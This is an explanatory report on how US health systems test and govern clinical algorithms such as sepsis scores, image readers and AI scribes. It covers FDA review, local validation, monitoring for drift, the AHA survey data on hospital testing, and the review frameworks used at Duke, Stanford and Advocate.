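# How health systems vet clinical algorithms before and after go-live

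## Clinical algorithms and the tests they go through

A clinical algorithm is software that turns patient data into a score, a finding, a recommendation or a text for use in care. Some algorithms predict which patients will fall ill, others read scans, and a newer group writes notes that doctors sign. Health systems, the organisations that run hospitals and clinics, decide which algorithms their staff will use. Before a health system decides, the developer (a software company, or sometimes the hospital itself) has normally tested the algorithm, and a regulator may have looked at the results. Many health systems test it again on their own patients, both before and after go-live, when staff first see the output in routine care.

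An algorithm's performance depends partly on where it runs. Hospitals differ in their patients, scanners and laboratory equipment, and in how and when staff record information, so an algorithm that did well on one set of records can do badly on another.

### Three families of tool

Risk scores run inside the electronic health record (EHR), the software that stores a hospital's patient records. They use vital signs, laboratory results, medication orders and similar entries to estimate the chance of an event. The company that sells the record software often supplies the scores too. Epic, which had 42% of the US acute care market in 2024 according to TechTarget, trained its own models for sepsis (a life-threatening response to infection), deterioration on the ward and readmission within 30 days. A sepsis score typically changes as new results arrive, and the software alerts a nurse or doctor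 when it is high enough.

Image-reading software takes a scan and returns a finding, such as a measurement or a mark around a suspected nodule. For example, one program analyses a stroke patient's head scan to tell a blocked vessel from a bleed, two conditions that need opposite treatment.

Tools that write text are the newest of the three. The best-known is the ambient scribe, which transcribes the conversation between doctor and patient and drafts the clinical note from it. SAN's *Move fast and heal things?* counts it among the most widely adopted AI tools in medicine. A sepsis score can be checked against whether the patient later developed sepsis, but there is no correct note to compare a scribe's draft with, so somebody has to look for what the scribe left out or made up.

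### Tests before the hospital sees the tool

Developers test mostly on data they already hold. In *Validation is not enough*, Kopanitsa (2026) distinguishes three usual tests, which use a set-aside part of the original data, data from a later period in the same health system, or data from a different institution. Testing on another institution's data is the hardest, and results often drop when developers do it. In *Machine Learning and Deep Learning for Early Disease Detection Across Modalities*, Aziz, Kacmaz and Aladwani (2026) cite a model for coronary artery disease whose score for ranking patients (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.89 on internal data to 0.83 on external data.

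In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews software that counts as a medical device, including much image-reading software. Abulibdeh, Cajas Ordóñez and colleagues (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, counted the AI devices that the FDA had cleared or approved by 5 December 2025 and found 78% of them in radiology. Most devices came through the 510(k) route, which requires a developer to show "substantial equivalence" to a device already on the market but does not require a prospective trial. The researchers could link only 34 of the 1,357 devices to a registered trial, and only three to a trial that measured patient outcomes such as deaths or readmissions. They found registrations through links in the FDA's summary pages, so they may have missed trials that began after clearance, but even if the true number were several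 times higher, most devices would still have no registered trial.

Developers usually test the software on stored data. *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery* reports that 68.6% of cleared orthopaedic devices had such a retrospective analysis, 8.6% had a formal clinical trial, and 22.8% had no reported clinical testing.

It is less clear whether device regulation covers risk scores in the health record. US law exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions, which the FDA explains in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026). The software must not analyse images or signals, must use ordinary medical information, must support a professional's judgement without directing it, and must let the professional independently review the basis for its recommendation. Image-reading software fails the first condition. On paper, a sepsis alert fails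 the last, because the FDA reasons that a clinician facing an urgent alarm is unlikely to have time for that review. Urgency also affects how the FDA treats other scores. It does not intend to enforce device rules on a score that predicts future cardiovascular events from weight, smoking, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does oversee the same score if it predicts events in the next 24 hours.

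Vetting is looser in practice than on paper. The FDA has never reviewed many of the scores that hospitals run in their records, as MIT researchers and their co-authors point out in a viewpoint in *The Lancet Digital Health*. It has reviewed some sepsis tools. MedTech Dive reported that the FDA authorised one, the Sepsis ImmunoScore, on the strength of a 750-person study at three sites. Innolitics' *Bayesian Health Sepsis Flagging Device* (2026) records another, cleared on 30 April 2026 after a test on past data from 7,732 hospital encounters at four hospitals.

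Tools that write text often fall outside review as well, since the exemption can cover patient summaries and discharge papers. The STAT opinion article *Medical AI safety research must be ramped up now* (2026) warned in January that many generative tools could now reach clinics without FDA vetting. *FDA seeks feedback on generative AI regulations* (Reuter, 2026) reported that in August the agency published a discussion paper on the "unique risks" of such tools and was still collecting views. A hospital may therefore have a regulator's review to consult for a scan reader, but only the vendor's own figures for a sepsis score or an AI scribe.

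### The checks a hospital can run

No single standard determines how hospitals test clinical algorithms. The possible stages, in order, are intake review, local validation, a silent trial, limited release, go-live, monitoring and withdrawal. A hospital may use all of them or only one or two. *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of published reviews, collects recurring recommendations and presents them as propositions, explicitly not as a validated checklist.

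Intake review needs documents and people, but no patient data. It is done by a governance committee, which approves algorithms, attaches conditions to them and can withdraw them. The committee asks what problem the tool is meant to solve and what evidence the developer has. *Advancing healthcare AI governance through a comprehensive maturity model* finds broad support for including data scientists, clinicians, lawyers, ethicists and patients, and for studying current care first to establish a clear need for the tool. The committee depends heavily on what the developer discloses. US rules had required records vendors to disclose 31 facts about each tool, a duty that a federal rule of October 2026 removes. In The Regulatory Review's *The Governance Gap in Clinical AI* (2026), Michael Craige argues that hospital committees were the real audience for these disclosures.

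Local validation means measuring the algorithm's performance on the hospital's own patients, usually by running it on past records and comparing its output with what happened. Someone has to extract the records and decide which patients count as cases, and doctors disagree about how to define a case of sepsis. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends local validation even for cleared software when the patients, equipment, image processing or workflow differ materially from those the developer worked with, a condition that a great many hospitals meet if it is read literally.

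In a silent trial, the hospital runs the algorithm on live data but hides its output from the staff treating the patients. This can expose faults that tests on past records miss, because past records are more complete than live ones. For example, a laboratory value may still be pending when the software needs it, or a nurse may not fill in a form until the end of the shift. A silent trial cannot show how staff will react to the alerts, because they do not see them.

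In a limited release, one ward or clinic gets the tool, and the hospital watches whether staff read the output, trust it, override it or change what they do. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* recommends gradual deployment with trained users and a rollback plan written in advance. It also recommends validating the whole pathway, including the clinician's response and the patient's outcome. At go-live, the hospital extends the tool to routine care and decides who receives its output and what they should do with it.

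Monitoring after go-live consists of repeated checks of the algorithm's inputs, outputs, use and results. The main reason for it is drift, a change over time in patients, data or practice that alters an algorithm's performance even when the software stays the same. A new laboratory analyser, a redesigned form, a different coding system or a shift in the mix of patients is enough to make past relationships between data and disease a poor guide to current ones. When performance falls too far, the hospital can restrict, suspend or retire the tool, and the review of reviews recommends writing down explicit criteria for that step. Without them, a committee has to debate what counts as unacceptable performance while the tool is still running.

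### Reading the numbers

Most risk scores and many image readers produce a number, and the hospital or the developer picks an alert threshold, the score at which the software notifies staff. At a given threshold, sensitivity is the share of true cases that the software flags, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it does not flag. Lowering the threshold alerts staff to more true cases but also to more non-cases, so sensitivity rises and specificity falls.

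Neither measure tells a nurse how seriously to take an alert. That is the job of positive predictive value (PPV), the share of flagged patients who have or develop the condition. PPV depends on prevalence, meaning how common the condition is among the patients the software scores:

PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ [sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)]

In a hypothetical example, two hospitals each run an algorithm with 60% sensitivity and 90% specificity on 1,000 patients. The condition it detects is present in 5% of patients at one hospital and 2% at the other.

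| | Prevalence 5% | Prevalence 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 50 | 20 |
| Correct alerts (60% of them) | 30 | 12 |
| Missed cases | 20 | 8 |
| Patients without the condition | 950 | 980 |
| False alerts (10% of them) | 95 | 98 |
| All alerts | 125 | 110 |
| PPV | 24% | 11% |

With identical software, staff in the hospital with more disease check about four patients to find one case, while staff in the other check about nine. Prevalence also varies between uses. Among the four tools that Kopanitsa studied, it ranged from under 7% for sepsis to more than 14% for a diagnostic aid in outpatient clinics. At 14.5%, about half the alerts from the algorithm in the table would be correct. The lower column is plausible for a real alert. IHPI's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, an account of a 2021 University of Michigan study, put the chance of sepsis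 after an alert from Epic's model at 12%, or eight patients to evaluate for each case.

A hospital has to validate an algorithm locally because it can't reliably calculate its PPV from its own prevalence and the developer's figures. The table holds sensitivity and specificity constant, but they vary between real hospitals. If they were constant, PPV would be higher where sepsis was more common. But Malcom reported in *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* that the Epic model performed worse in centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses at once.

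The figure developers quote most often is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). It is the probability that the algorithm scores a random case above a random non-case, where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. It summarizes performance across all possible thresholds and does not depend on prevalence. It is therefore useful for comparing models on the same data but nearly useless for predicting workload, since the two hospitals in the table could have the same AUROC. Aziz and colleagues stress this limitation for rare diseases, where even a small false-positive rate can produce many more false referrals than true detections.

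Calibration is how closely predicted risks match observed rates. If an algorithm gives each of 100 patients a 20% risk, about 20 of them should have the event. An algorithm can rank patients well and still be badly calibrated. If it doubles everyone's risk, for instance, a threshold of "20% risk" flags too many people. A common summary measure is the calibration slope, which is 1 when predicted and observed risks rise in step and falls below 1 when the predictions are too extreme.

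Drift can reduce a tool's calibration before it noticeably affects the AUROC. Kopanitsa followed four unchanged tools in a large healthcare organisation for 18 to 24 months. For the tool that predicted deterioration on the ward, the AUROC fell only from 0.82 to 0.81 in the first six months, while the calibration slope fell from 1.01 to 0.88. They later fell to 0.78 and 0.71 respectively. A hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have noticed the problem late. The loss of calibration was more closely associated with missing inputs than with changes in patient demographics. This suggests that the cause may lie in the hospital's own data and routines, though the study covers only one organisation and shows only an association.

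An algorithm that does well on all of these measures may still not make patients better off. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence for Early Sepsis Prediction Using Dynamic Clinical Data* points out that the benefit of sepsis alerts depends on who receives them, whether their number is manageable and what the recipient does next.

### Two questions and the evidence on them

This section covers what a hospital's own checks catch that the developer's tests miss, and where those checks fail because nobody has the time, data or skill to do them.

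National surveys can show how many hospitals report testing their algorithms and which ones do not, but they reveal little about how good the tests were. Health systems' own accounts of their review process supply that detail, but the people who built the process usually write them, and a committee has little reason to publish that it approved a bad tool.

Local validation studies give the most direct evidence of what a hospital's checks add, because they compare the developer's figures with the hospital's. Most use past records, however, and a tool's positive predictive value on those records may not show whether it helps in practice. Silent trials run the software under live conditions without showing clinicians its output. Finding out whether care or outcomes improve requires a controlled trial, which compares patients treated with and without the tool. These trials are expensive, and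 each covers one tool in a few places.

Monitoring reports show a decline in a tool's performance only where someone was checking for it. Incident reports and outside audits identify failures that everyone missed, but they rarely record how often the same tool worked, which is needed to calculate a failure rate. Data on costs and staffing explain why a hospital skips a check but do not show what harm the check would have prevented.

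Most of the published evidence comes from large US academic centres, which employ data scientists and have an interest in publishing. This evidence is adequate for judging what careful testing can find, but much weaker for judging what happens in hospitals that cannot test, because those hospitals seldom produce studies.

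## What national surveys show about hospital testing

Small hospitals rarely publish studies of their algorithms, but many answer surveys. The most useful is the annual information technology survey by the American Hospital Association (AHA), a trade body for US hospitals. Since 2023 the AHA has asked hospitals about machine learning and other predictive models, including whether they test them on their own data. Researchers have counted the answers in different ways, so estimates of the share of hospitals that test their models for accuracy include 61% and 82%.

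### Who answers

The AHA sends the survey to the chief executive of every US hospital and asks that the person who knows most about the hospital's health IT, usually the chief information officer, complete it. ONC, the federal office for health information technology, funds the survey and publishes analyses covering nonfederal acute care hospitals, which excludes veterans' hospitals. Of the eligible hospitals, 2,547 (58%) replied in 2023 and 2,253 (51%) in 2024. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) reports 2,351 replies (55%) for 2025.

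*Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems* (Huang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) found that in 2023 and 2024, hospitals that did not reply were more often small, rural and independent than those that did. To correct for this, analysts estimate each hospital's chance of replying from its size, ownership, region and similar characteristics, then weight each respondent by the inverse of that chance. If hospitals of a certain kind had a 25% chance of replying, each one that did reply counts as four.

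Weighting corrects only for characteristics that the analysts can observe. Small rural hospitals whose IT director has time to fill in a survey may also be the ones with time to test an algorithm. If so, the national figures for testing are too high, and weighting by size or location will not correct them.

### How many hospitals use AI

In 2025, 81% of hospitals used some kind of AI, with 69% using predictive models and 77% using generative AI, which produces text or other content. The most common single use was ambient documentation by AI scribes, at 73%, compared with 70% for predicting inpatients' risks. About 55% used AI to help interpret medical images, and 34% used it to write discharge summaries.

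The 2025 survey results are hard to compare with those from earlier years. ONC reported that 66% of hospitals used predictive models in 2023 and 71% in 2024, counting models that display their output in the EHR or in an app linked to it. In 2025 the AHA asked separately about models inside and outside the record, and 57% of hospitals reported predictive models inside it. The lower figure is poor evidence that hospitals switched models off, because the wording had changed and ONC had excluded "don't know" answers from its calculation, while Richwine and colleagues grouped them with the non-users.

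Hospitals' use of generative AI has grown too much for differences in survey wording to explain. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and Richwine, 2025) found that 31.5% of hospitals used generative AI integrated with their electronic health records in 2024, and another 24.7% planned to within a year. The comparable figure for 2025 is 61%, higher than the 56.2% implied by those plans. The headline figure of 77% also includes tools that run outside the record.

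A commercial survey found a lower figure. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Health system AI adoption surges in 2026 with execs reporting increased ROI*, the market research firm Eliciting Insights polled 120 health systems and found that 75% used at least one AI application in 2026, up from 59% a year earlier. The results do not conflict, because this survey counts a system of twenty hospitals once, while the AHA survey can count it twenty times.

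### Two ways of counting the hospitals that test

In 2023 and 2024, the AHA asked hospitals what share of their predictive models "have been evaluated using data from your hospital or health system", with the options all, most, some, few, none and don't know. Hospitals answered separately for accuracy (such as sensitivity and specificity) and bias (such as a difference in false positives between racial groups). The 2024 figures also cover evaluation or monitoring after go-live.

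In one of the first national analyses, published in *Health Affairs*, Paige Nong of the University of Minnesota and colleagues found that 61% of hospitals with predictive models tested them for accuracy in 2023 and 44% tested them for bias (McDill, 2025, *New study analyzes hospitals’ use of AI-assisted predictive tools*). ONC's headline figures for 2024 were 82% for accuracy and 74% for bias. These figures suggest that bias testing rose by 30 percentage points in a year.

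Most of that rise comes from a difference in how hospitals were counted. ONC's headline figure includes every hospital that tested at least a few of its models, while Nong and colleagues counted only hospitals that tested most or all of them. ONC also published the stricter count, and its 2023 figures on that measure are close to those of Nong and colleagues.

| Share of hospitals with predictive models that tested them | 2023, at least a few models | 2023, most or all | 2024, at least a few models | 2024, most or all |
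|---|---|---|---|---|
| For accuracy | 80% | 63% | 82% | 71% |
| For bias | 73% | 44% | 74% | 57% |
| After go-live | no data | no data | 79% | 58% |

Testing barely changed between the two years on the looser count, but on the stricter count, testing for accuracy rose by 8 percentage points and testing for bias by 13. It seems that hospitals already testing some of their models began testing more, while few others started testing. Huang and colleagues used their own sample and weights and found nearly the same rise on the stricter count, from 62.6% to 70.7% for accuracy and from 45% to 56.9% for bias. Their agreement with ONC rules out an arithmetic error, but both teams used the same survey answers.

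The stricter count is more useful for judging safety. The looser count would include a hospital that tested only one of its twenty models, even though that test does nothing for patients scored by the other nineteen.

Everson and colleagues report somewhat lower figures for 2024, again on the stricter count: 66% for accuracy, 53% for bias and 53% for monitoring. Their sample had 1,752 hospitals, compared with ONC's 1,587, and included hospitals whose models ran outside the record, which probably test less. They found that 47% of hospitals applied all three checks to most or all of their models, while 33% applied none of the checks that widely. The 33% includes any hospital that tested some of its models, but not most, so the paper's discussion goes too far in treating the whole group as having followed none of the practices.

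### The hospitals that do not know

In the AHA's 2024 survey, 15% of hospitals with predictive models answered "don't know" about accuracy testing, 21% about bias testing and 18% about monitoring. Most of the others had evaluated at least a few models, leaving only about 3% that reported no accuracy testing, 5% no bias testing and 3% no monitoring. So for most of the hospitals not counted in ONC's headline figures, the respondent didn't know whether the models had been evaluated.

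Those hospitals count as not testing in the published percentages. If they had all tested most of their models, the stricter count would rise from 71% to 86% for accuracy, from 57% to 78% for bias and from 58% to 76% for monitoring. The true figures could lie anywhere in those ranges, or below them if respondents overstate what their hospitals do.

Respondents may not know about testing done by their own radiology department, or by the health system's head office for all its hospitals. It is also possible that nobody tested anything and nobody keeps a list. Huang and colleagues report that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024, which is close to the share of "don't know" answers on testing. Somebody who doesn't know who built a model is unlikely to know how it was tested. The one-year jump seems more likely to come from a few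 large systems giving one answer for all their hospitals than from a sudden loss of knowledge, though the published data cannot confirm this.

Even if the explanation is innocent, a person in charge of a hospital's software who does not know whether anyone has tested its models has no earlier result to compare with when a model starts to behave oddly.

### Which hospitals test less

ONC broke down the 2024 answers by hospital type. The testing columns below match the stricter count. A critical access hospital has fewer than 25 beds and is at least 35 miles from the next hospital.

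| Type of hospital | Uses predictive models | Tests for accuracy | Tests for bias | Monitors after go-live |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 37% | 41% | 31% | 38% |
| Member of a multi-hospital system | 86% | 76% | 62% | 62% |
| Critical access | 50% | 59% | 47% | 47% |
| Other than critical access | 80% | 74% | 60% | 61% |
| Rural | 56% | 60% | 50% | 51% |
| Urban | 81% | 75% | 61% | 62% |
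| On another vendor's EHR | 50% | 52% | 45% | 49% |
| On the leading vendor's EHR | 90% | 80% | 64% | 63% |
| Fewer than 100 beds | 59% | 65% | 52% | 53% |
| 400 beds or more | 96% | 74% | 61% | 65% |

System membership makes much more difference than size. Large hospitals are 9 percentage points more likely than small ones to test for accuracy, while system members are 35 points more likely than independent hospitals. The gap between members and independents was 22 points in 2023, and it grew because testing rose from 66% to 76% among members and fell from 44% to 41% among independents. Critical access hospitals stayed at 59%, and hospitals using smaller vendors' record systems went from 53% to 52%. The national improvement therefore took place almost entirely in hospitals that were already more likely to test.

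Some of the gap may come from the wording of the question, which covers tests on data from "your hospital or health system". A 30-bed hospital in a large system can truthfully answer yes if the system tested the model on patients at its main city hospital, while an independent hospital can count only its own tests. Sensitivity and PPV can both differ between the small hospital and the main one, so the small hospital may know little more about how the model performs on its own wards than an independent hospital does.

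Independent hospitals are much less likely than system members to test their models, but they are also less likely to use predictive models at all. Multiplying the table's figures gives about 22% of all independent hospitals using predictive models without reporting that they tested most of them for accuracy, compared with about 21% of system members. Because roughly seven in ten US hospitals belong to a system, most of the hospitals that use models without reporting this testing are system members.

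Nong and colleagues found that testing was also more common in hospitals with high operating margins and in those that had developed their own models, as Healthcare Dive reported. The second finding is unsurprising, because a team that builds a model from its own patients' records already has the data and skill to measure its accuracy, and has probably done so during development. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* contrasts these hospitals with those that get an algorithm from their EHR vendor, as 80% of hospitals with predictive models did in 2024. But in ONC's comparison, customers of the leading vendor, Epic, report more testing than customers of its competitors, so buying from a vendor does not in itself prevent testing. The comparison does not adjust for hospital size or system membership, and Epic's customers may simply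 have more resources.

For-profit hospitals report the most testing, with 83% testing for accuracy, 83% testing for bias and 81% monitoring. In every other group, the rate of testing for bias is well below the rate for accuracy. The three for-profit figures may be nearly equal because a few chains each gave a single answer for all their hospitals. The 2024 sample included only 222 for-profit hospitals, so a handful of such answers could produce the whole result.

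### Did hospitals that test less adopt generative AI sooner?

Everson and colleagues divided hospitals into those already using generative AI in the electronic health record in 2024, those planning to within a year, and the rest. They compared how many of the three checks hospitals in each group applied to most or all of their predictive models. They concluded that hospitals with less robust evaluation were more likely to be early adopters, which suggests that the hospitals least able to test new tools adopted them first.

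Hospitals that applied one check were the most likely to already use generative AI (61%), followed by those that applied two (55%), all three (40%) and none (28%). More than half of the hospitals that applied none had no plans to use it in the coming year.

The difference in generative AI use between hospitals with one check and those with three is also smaller than it first appears. Among hospitals that either used generative AI or planned to within a year, 78% of those with one check already used it, compared with 50% of those with three. Adjusting for size, ownership, software vendor and other characteristics cut this 28-point difference by more than half, to 12 points (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 19.6). The group with one check is also small, at about a tenth of the hospitals with predictive models.

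The remaining difference may reflect caution, as Everson and colleagues suggest that some hospitals that test everything want more evidence before they adopt a new kind of tool. The source of a hospital's predictive models mattered more. Among hospitals using or about to use generative AI, those with predictive models from their EHR vendor were 22 percentage points more likely to have it already. Many hospitals probably adopted it when their vendor offered it, regardless of their capacity to test. The 2024 evaluation data covered only predictive models, so they do not show whether hospitals tested the generative tools.

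By 2025, generative AI had spread to hospitals that still lagged in using predictive models. Richwine and colleagues found that critical access hospitals were 8 percentage points less likely than others to use predictive models, after adjusting for other characteristics, but found no significant difference for generative AI. These hospitals, which report below-average testing of risk scores, are therefore adopting tools that have no agreed test.

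### Who is accountable for testing

In 2024 the AHA also asked hospitals who was accountable for evaluating predictive models, and they could choose more than one answer. The most common answer was a committee or task force specifically for such models (66% of hospitals), followed by division or department leaders (60%), a committee for clinical decision support or another general committee (56%), a designated senior executive such as the chief information officer (55%) and IT staff (41%). Only 3% chose "none of the above".

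ONC reports that 74% of hospitals named more than one accountable party, and 58% named three or more. It compares this with banks, where front-line staff, risk managers and internal auditors each check a quantitative model in turn. The comparison is generous to hospitals, because a bank gives each group a different job, whereas the survey answers show only that several parties share a duty. They do not show which party would run the test, or which could order a failing model withdrawn from use.

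Data on who is accountable for evaluation help explain the "don't know" answers. The chief information officer usually completes the survey, yet 45% of hospitals had no designated senior executive accountable for evaluation, and hospitals named IT staff least often. In many hospitals, the person answering the AHA's question about testing may not be responsible for it.

### What "evaluated" can mean

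The AHA does not define "evaluated" beyond its short examples. It does not ask how many patients a test included, what the result was or what the hospital did about it. A hospital that compares a sepsis score with two years of its own records and one that looks over forty alerts and finds them reasonable can both report that they evaluated the model for accuracy. So can a hospital that found poor performance and left the model running.

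In a smaller survey, the Center for Connected Medicine at UPMC, a Pittsburgh health system, and the firm KLAS Research asked 25 health system executives how they validate AI. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Survey*, some ran formal test cases with the vendor and required managers to sign off, while others relied on limited pilots, sandbox trials or comparisons with human output. Some said that validation was difficult when the AI was built into a vendor's platform or when they could not easily run it on their own data. Twenty-five executives cannot represent the country, but all of these practices could be reported as evaluation on the AHA form.

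The word "models" is just as broad, covering every predictive model, including administrative ones. In 2024, 61% of hospitals with predictive models used them for billing and 67% for scheduling. A hospital could test its no-show predictor and its billing model, but not its sepsis score, and still report that it had tested most of its models. Image-reading software, however, did not appear on the AHA's list of uses until 2025, so respondents in 2023 and 2024 may not have had it in mind.

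All the survey answers are self-reports, usually from one person per hospital. Huang and colleagues warn that respondents may misremember, interpret questions differently, or give the answer that sounds respectable. That last bias is probably stronger for testing than for adoption, since few executives would want to report that their hospital uses models it has never checked. Nobody has compared the answers with hospitals' own test records on a national scale, and outside audits that inspect documents cover far fewer hospitals.

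### The questions on generative tools

The testing figures stop at 2024, before most hospitals had generative AI. In its *2025 AHA Annual Survey Information Technology Supplement* (2025), the American Hospital Association (AHA) asked hospitals what share of their generative AI tools they had evaluated on local data for accuracy, for bias and after go-live. It gave "usefulness of generated text" as the example of accuracy. A drafted note can be useful and still contain an invented symptom, so a hospital could report that it had evaluated a tool for accuracy without having looked for errors. The AHA also asked what share of tools hospitals had development and testing information for, and whether users could see that information.

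Richwine and colleagues, who analysed the 2025 survey, report on adoption, suppliers and uses but not on testing, and no one else appears to have published an analysis of the testing answers. Ambient documentation was among the most widely used tools, and 73% of hospitals had it in 2025, but there is no published national figure for how many had tested it.

The following year's form (American Hospital Association, 2026) keeps the questions on testing and accountability and adds agentic AI, meaning software that completes tasks on its own. It also lists specific tools for the first time, and hospitals report whether they routinely use a sepsis algorithm, a fall-risk algorithm, or software that flags bleeding on head scans or a collapsed lung on chest X-rays. The testing questions still cover all of a hospital's predictive models together, so unless a hospital answers "all" or "none", its reply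 will not show whether it tested the sepsis algorithm or only another model, such as one that predicts missed appointments.

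## How health systems describe their own review process

Most hospitals in the AHA's 2024 survey said a dedicated committee was accountable for evaluating predictive models. The AHA did not ask how these committees work, but some health systems have published accounts of their review processes. Three are detailed enough to show how a tool moves from request to routine use. They come from Duke Health in North Carolina, Stanford Health Care in California and Advocate Health, which has hospitals across the Southeast and Midwest.

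Duke calls its programme Algorithm-Based Clinical Decision Support (ABCDS) Oversight. The programme has been adding models since January 2021, according to *A framework for the oversight and local deployment* (Bedoya, Economou-Zavlanos and colleagues, 2022). Stanford reviews tools with a FURM ("fair, useful and reliable AI models") assessment. *Standing on FURM ground* (Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues, 2024) explains the method and reports on the first six tools. Advocate calls its framework FAIR-AI. *A practical framework for appropriate implementation and review of artificial intelligence (FAIR-AI)* (Wells, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) lists the questions its reviewers ask.

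The people who built each process also wrote the account of it. All three systems have ties to medical schools, which gives them statisticians and data scientists that a small hospital lacks. Wells and colleagues expect that smaller systems will need regional partners to review their riskiest tools.

### What sets off a review

Duke's review process starts with a register in which staff must enter every electronic algorithm that may affect patient care, according to Duke AI Health's *New Requirements For Algorithms that Involve Patient Care at Duke*. The rule covers formulas that clinicians agreed on as well as models trained on data.

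Advocate's review has a different scope. It covers software with no direct link to care, such as cybersecurity or hiring tools, but excludes simple scoring systems whose users can judge the result for themselves. Duke would therefore register a points-based sepsis checklist, but Advocate would not review it. Advocate also excludes research tools that patients have consented to and physical medical devices with built-in AI. Wells and colleagues justify the last exclusion by citing the FDA's rules for devices. That reason is weaker than it looks, because few AI devices have been tested in a registered trial and the FDA does not test them on Advocate's patients.

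Stanford requires an assessment of every AI system proposed for deployment. The process begins when a "requestor" brings an idea to the data science team. The requestor may be a clinician with a problem, a researcher with a model or a company with a product. The team also looks for problems by interviewing managers and shadowing staff.

All three processes depend on someone submitting a tool for review. When a hospital buys a new product, someone has to sign for it, but a feature that arrives in a routine update of the record software may have no requestor. Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026), in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, warn that frequent updates can change a tool's risks and that staff do not always know which parts of their workflow use AI. They recommend a searchable inventory of all clinical AI tools that names the person accountable for each. Duke's register serves this purpose,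 Advocate requires an inventory, and Stanford's IT department keeps a record of deployed AI systems. An inventory will still miss new features unless someone regularly compares it with what the vendor has installed.

### Who sits on the committee and who can refuse

Duke's committee includes senior people from the hospital and the medical school. Duke AI Health's *The ABCDS Oversight Committee*, an undated list of members, names the vice dean for data science and the chief health information officer as co-chairs. The committee has three subcommittees, for regulation, evaluation, and implementation and monitoring. The subcommittee chairs include a lawyer, a biostatistician, several doctors and the head of the board that approves research on human subjects. Nursing has two seats on the main committee. The list includes no patient representative, although many published frameworks recommend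 one.

Stanford separates the people who assess a tool from those who decide on it. A data scientist coordinates the assessment, and specialists in medicine, IT, finance and ethics each write a part. The report then goes to an executive committee of hospital and medical school leaders, which meets monthly. The committee recommends which tools should advance and receive computing capacity, support staff and money, so in practice it can stop most projects by declining to fund them.

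In Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026), Christopher Sharp, Stanford's chief medical information officer, says its leaders attend in person, unlike executives who delegate the work and wait for a report. He also argues that a department can no longer try out a tool just because it looks interesting, since a project outside the wider strategy will fail and the money will be lost.

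Advocate sends only some tools to its governance committee. A data scientist first reviews each tool with its "business owner", the leader responsible for deploying it. For a clinical tool, this is a clinical leader. If they rate the tool high-risk, the committee can let it proceed under high-risk conditions, restrict it to a pilot or research study, or refuse it. Wells and colleagues add that the staff who screen requests must be able to reject those with poor documentation. Otherwise they spend their time hunting for information the requester should have supplied.

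This arrangement gives the business owner a great deal of influence. They fill in the request, find the evidence of benefit, help set the risk tier and later certify that the tool is working. A data scientist is there to object, but may know much less about the ward. Joyce and colleagues recommend a separate governance team that shares as few members as possible with the team deploying the tool. Stanford's process is closer to this, though its data science team also builds and deploys models.

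### How Advocate sets its risk tiers

Advocate sorts tools into low, moderate and high risk. Reviewers begin with ten screening questions, and a tool must pass all of them to count as low-risk. For example, they ask whether the tool could do more than minor harm, whether users would struggle to understand how it reached its output, and whether monitoring it would require advanced expertise. They also ask whether it supports the diagnosis, treatment or prevention of disease. A sepsis score from the records vendor does, so it would go to in-depth review.

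That review has 16 numbered questions, and a single high-risk answer puts the tool in the top tier. The sepsis score could get there in several ways:

- It seems to need FDA clearance for its intended use and does not have it.
- Nobody can show that it performs well in all key groups of patients.
- Its methods are secret or too complex to understand, and an error could do more than minor harm.
- The evidence from other hospitals is not strong enough to make local validation unnecessary.

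The last of these would probably be enough on its own, given how much the performance of Epic's model varied between hospitals. Wells and colleagues suggest that in some fields, such as radiology, the developer's data may resemble the hospital's so closely that no local check is needed. But scanners and patients also differ between hospitals, so reviewers would need evidence of that resemblance for each product.

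A high-risk rating at Advocate can mean that a tool is dangerous or that too little is known about it, so a fairly harmless product may end up in the top tier because its vendor disclosed almost nothing. This is reasonable if the purpose is to decide what the committee should review, and it gives vendors a reason to disclose more. But some of the questions are so broad that, read literally, they place any tool that records people in the top tier, including every ambient scribe.

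The moderate tier is for tools that could cause more than minor harm, but where the surrounding workflow controls that risk, for instance by having a person check each output before anyone acts on it. The same software can therefore be moderate-risk on one ward and high-risk on another. Wells and colleagues chose not to calculate a numerical risk score, because the necessary data rarely exist and a weighted total can hide one serious problem. This leaves the rating to the reviewers' judgment. Wells and colleagues acknowledge that different reviewers may reach different ratings and that the questions may need rewording as a result.

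Since Advocate introduced the framework, reviewers have rated about half of all tools low-risk. Any tool that supports diagnosis or treatment triggers the in-depth review, so most of the low-risk tools are presumably administrative software, and the figure doesn't show how risky clinical algorithms are.

Callahan and colleagues describe stages of assessment at Stanford but no risk tiers. Duke Health's *Real-World Readiness Checkpoint* (2024), a draft checklist, is for tools on a "fast track", so Duke has at least two review routes. The checklist does not state which tools qualify.

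### What the vendor and the requester must supply

Advocate's request form covers the problem to be solved, the exact intended use, the expected benefits, the worst that could happen, any FDA approvals, and published and unpublished information on how the developer built and tested the tool. The business owner has to get much of this from the vendor. Wells and colleagues report that many tools lack the evidence to support their use and need further research or a pilot first. The hospital or the vendor has to pay for that work. Requests for information may become harder to enforce now that records vendors are losing their federal duty to disclose.

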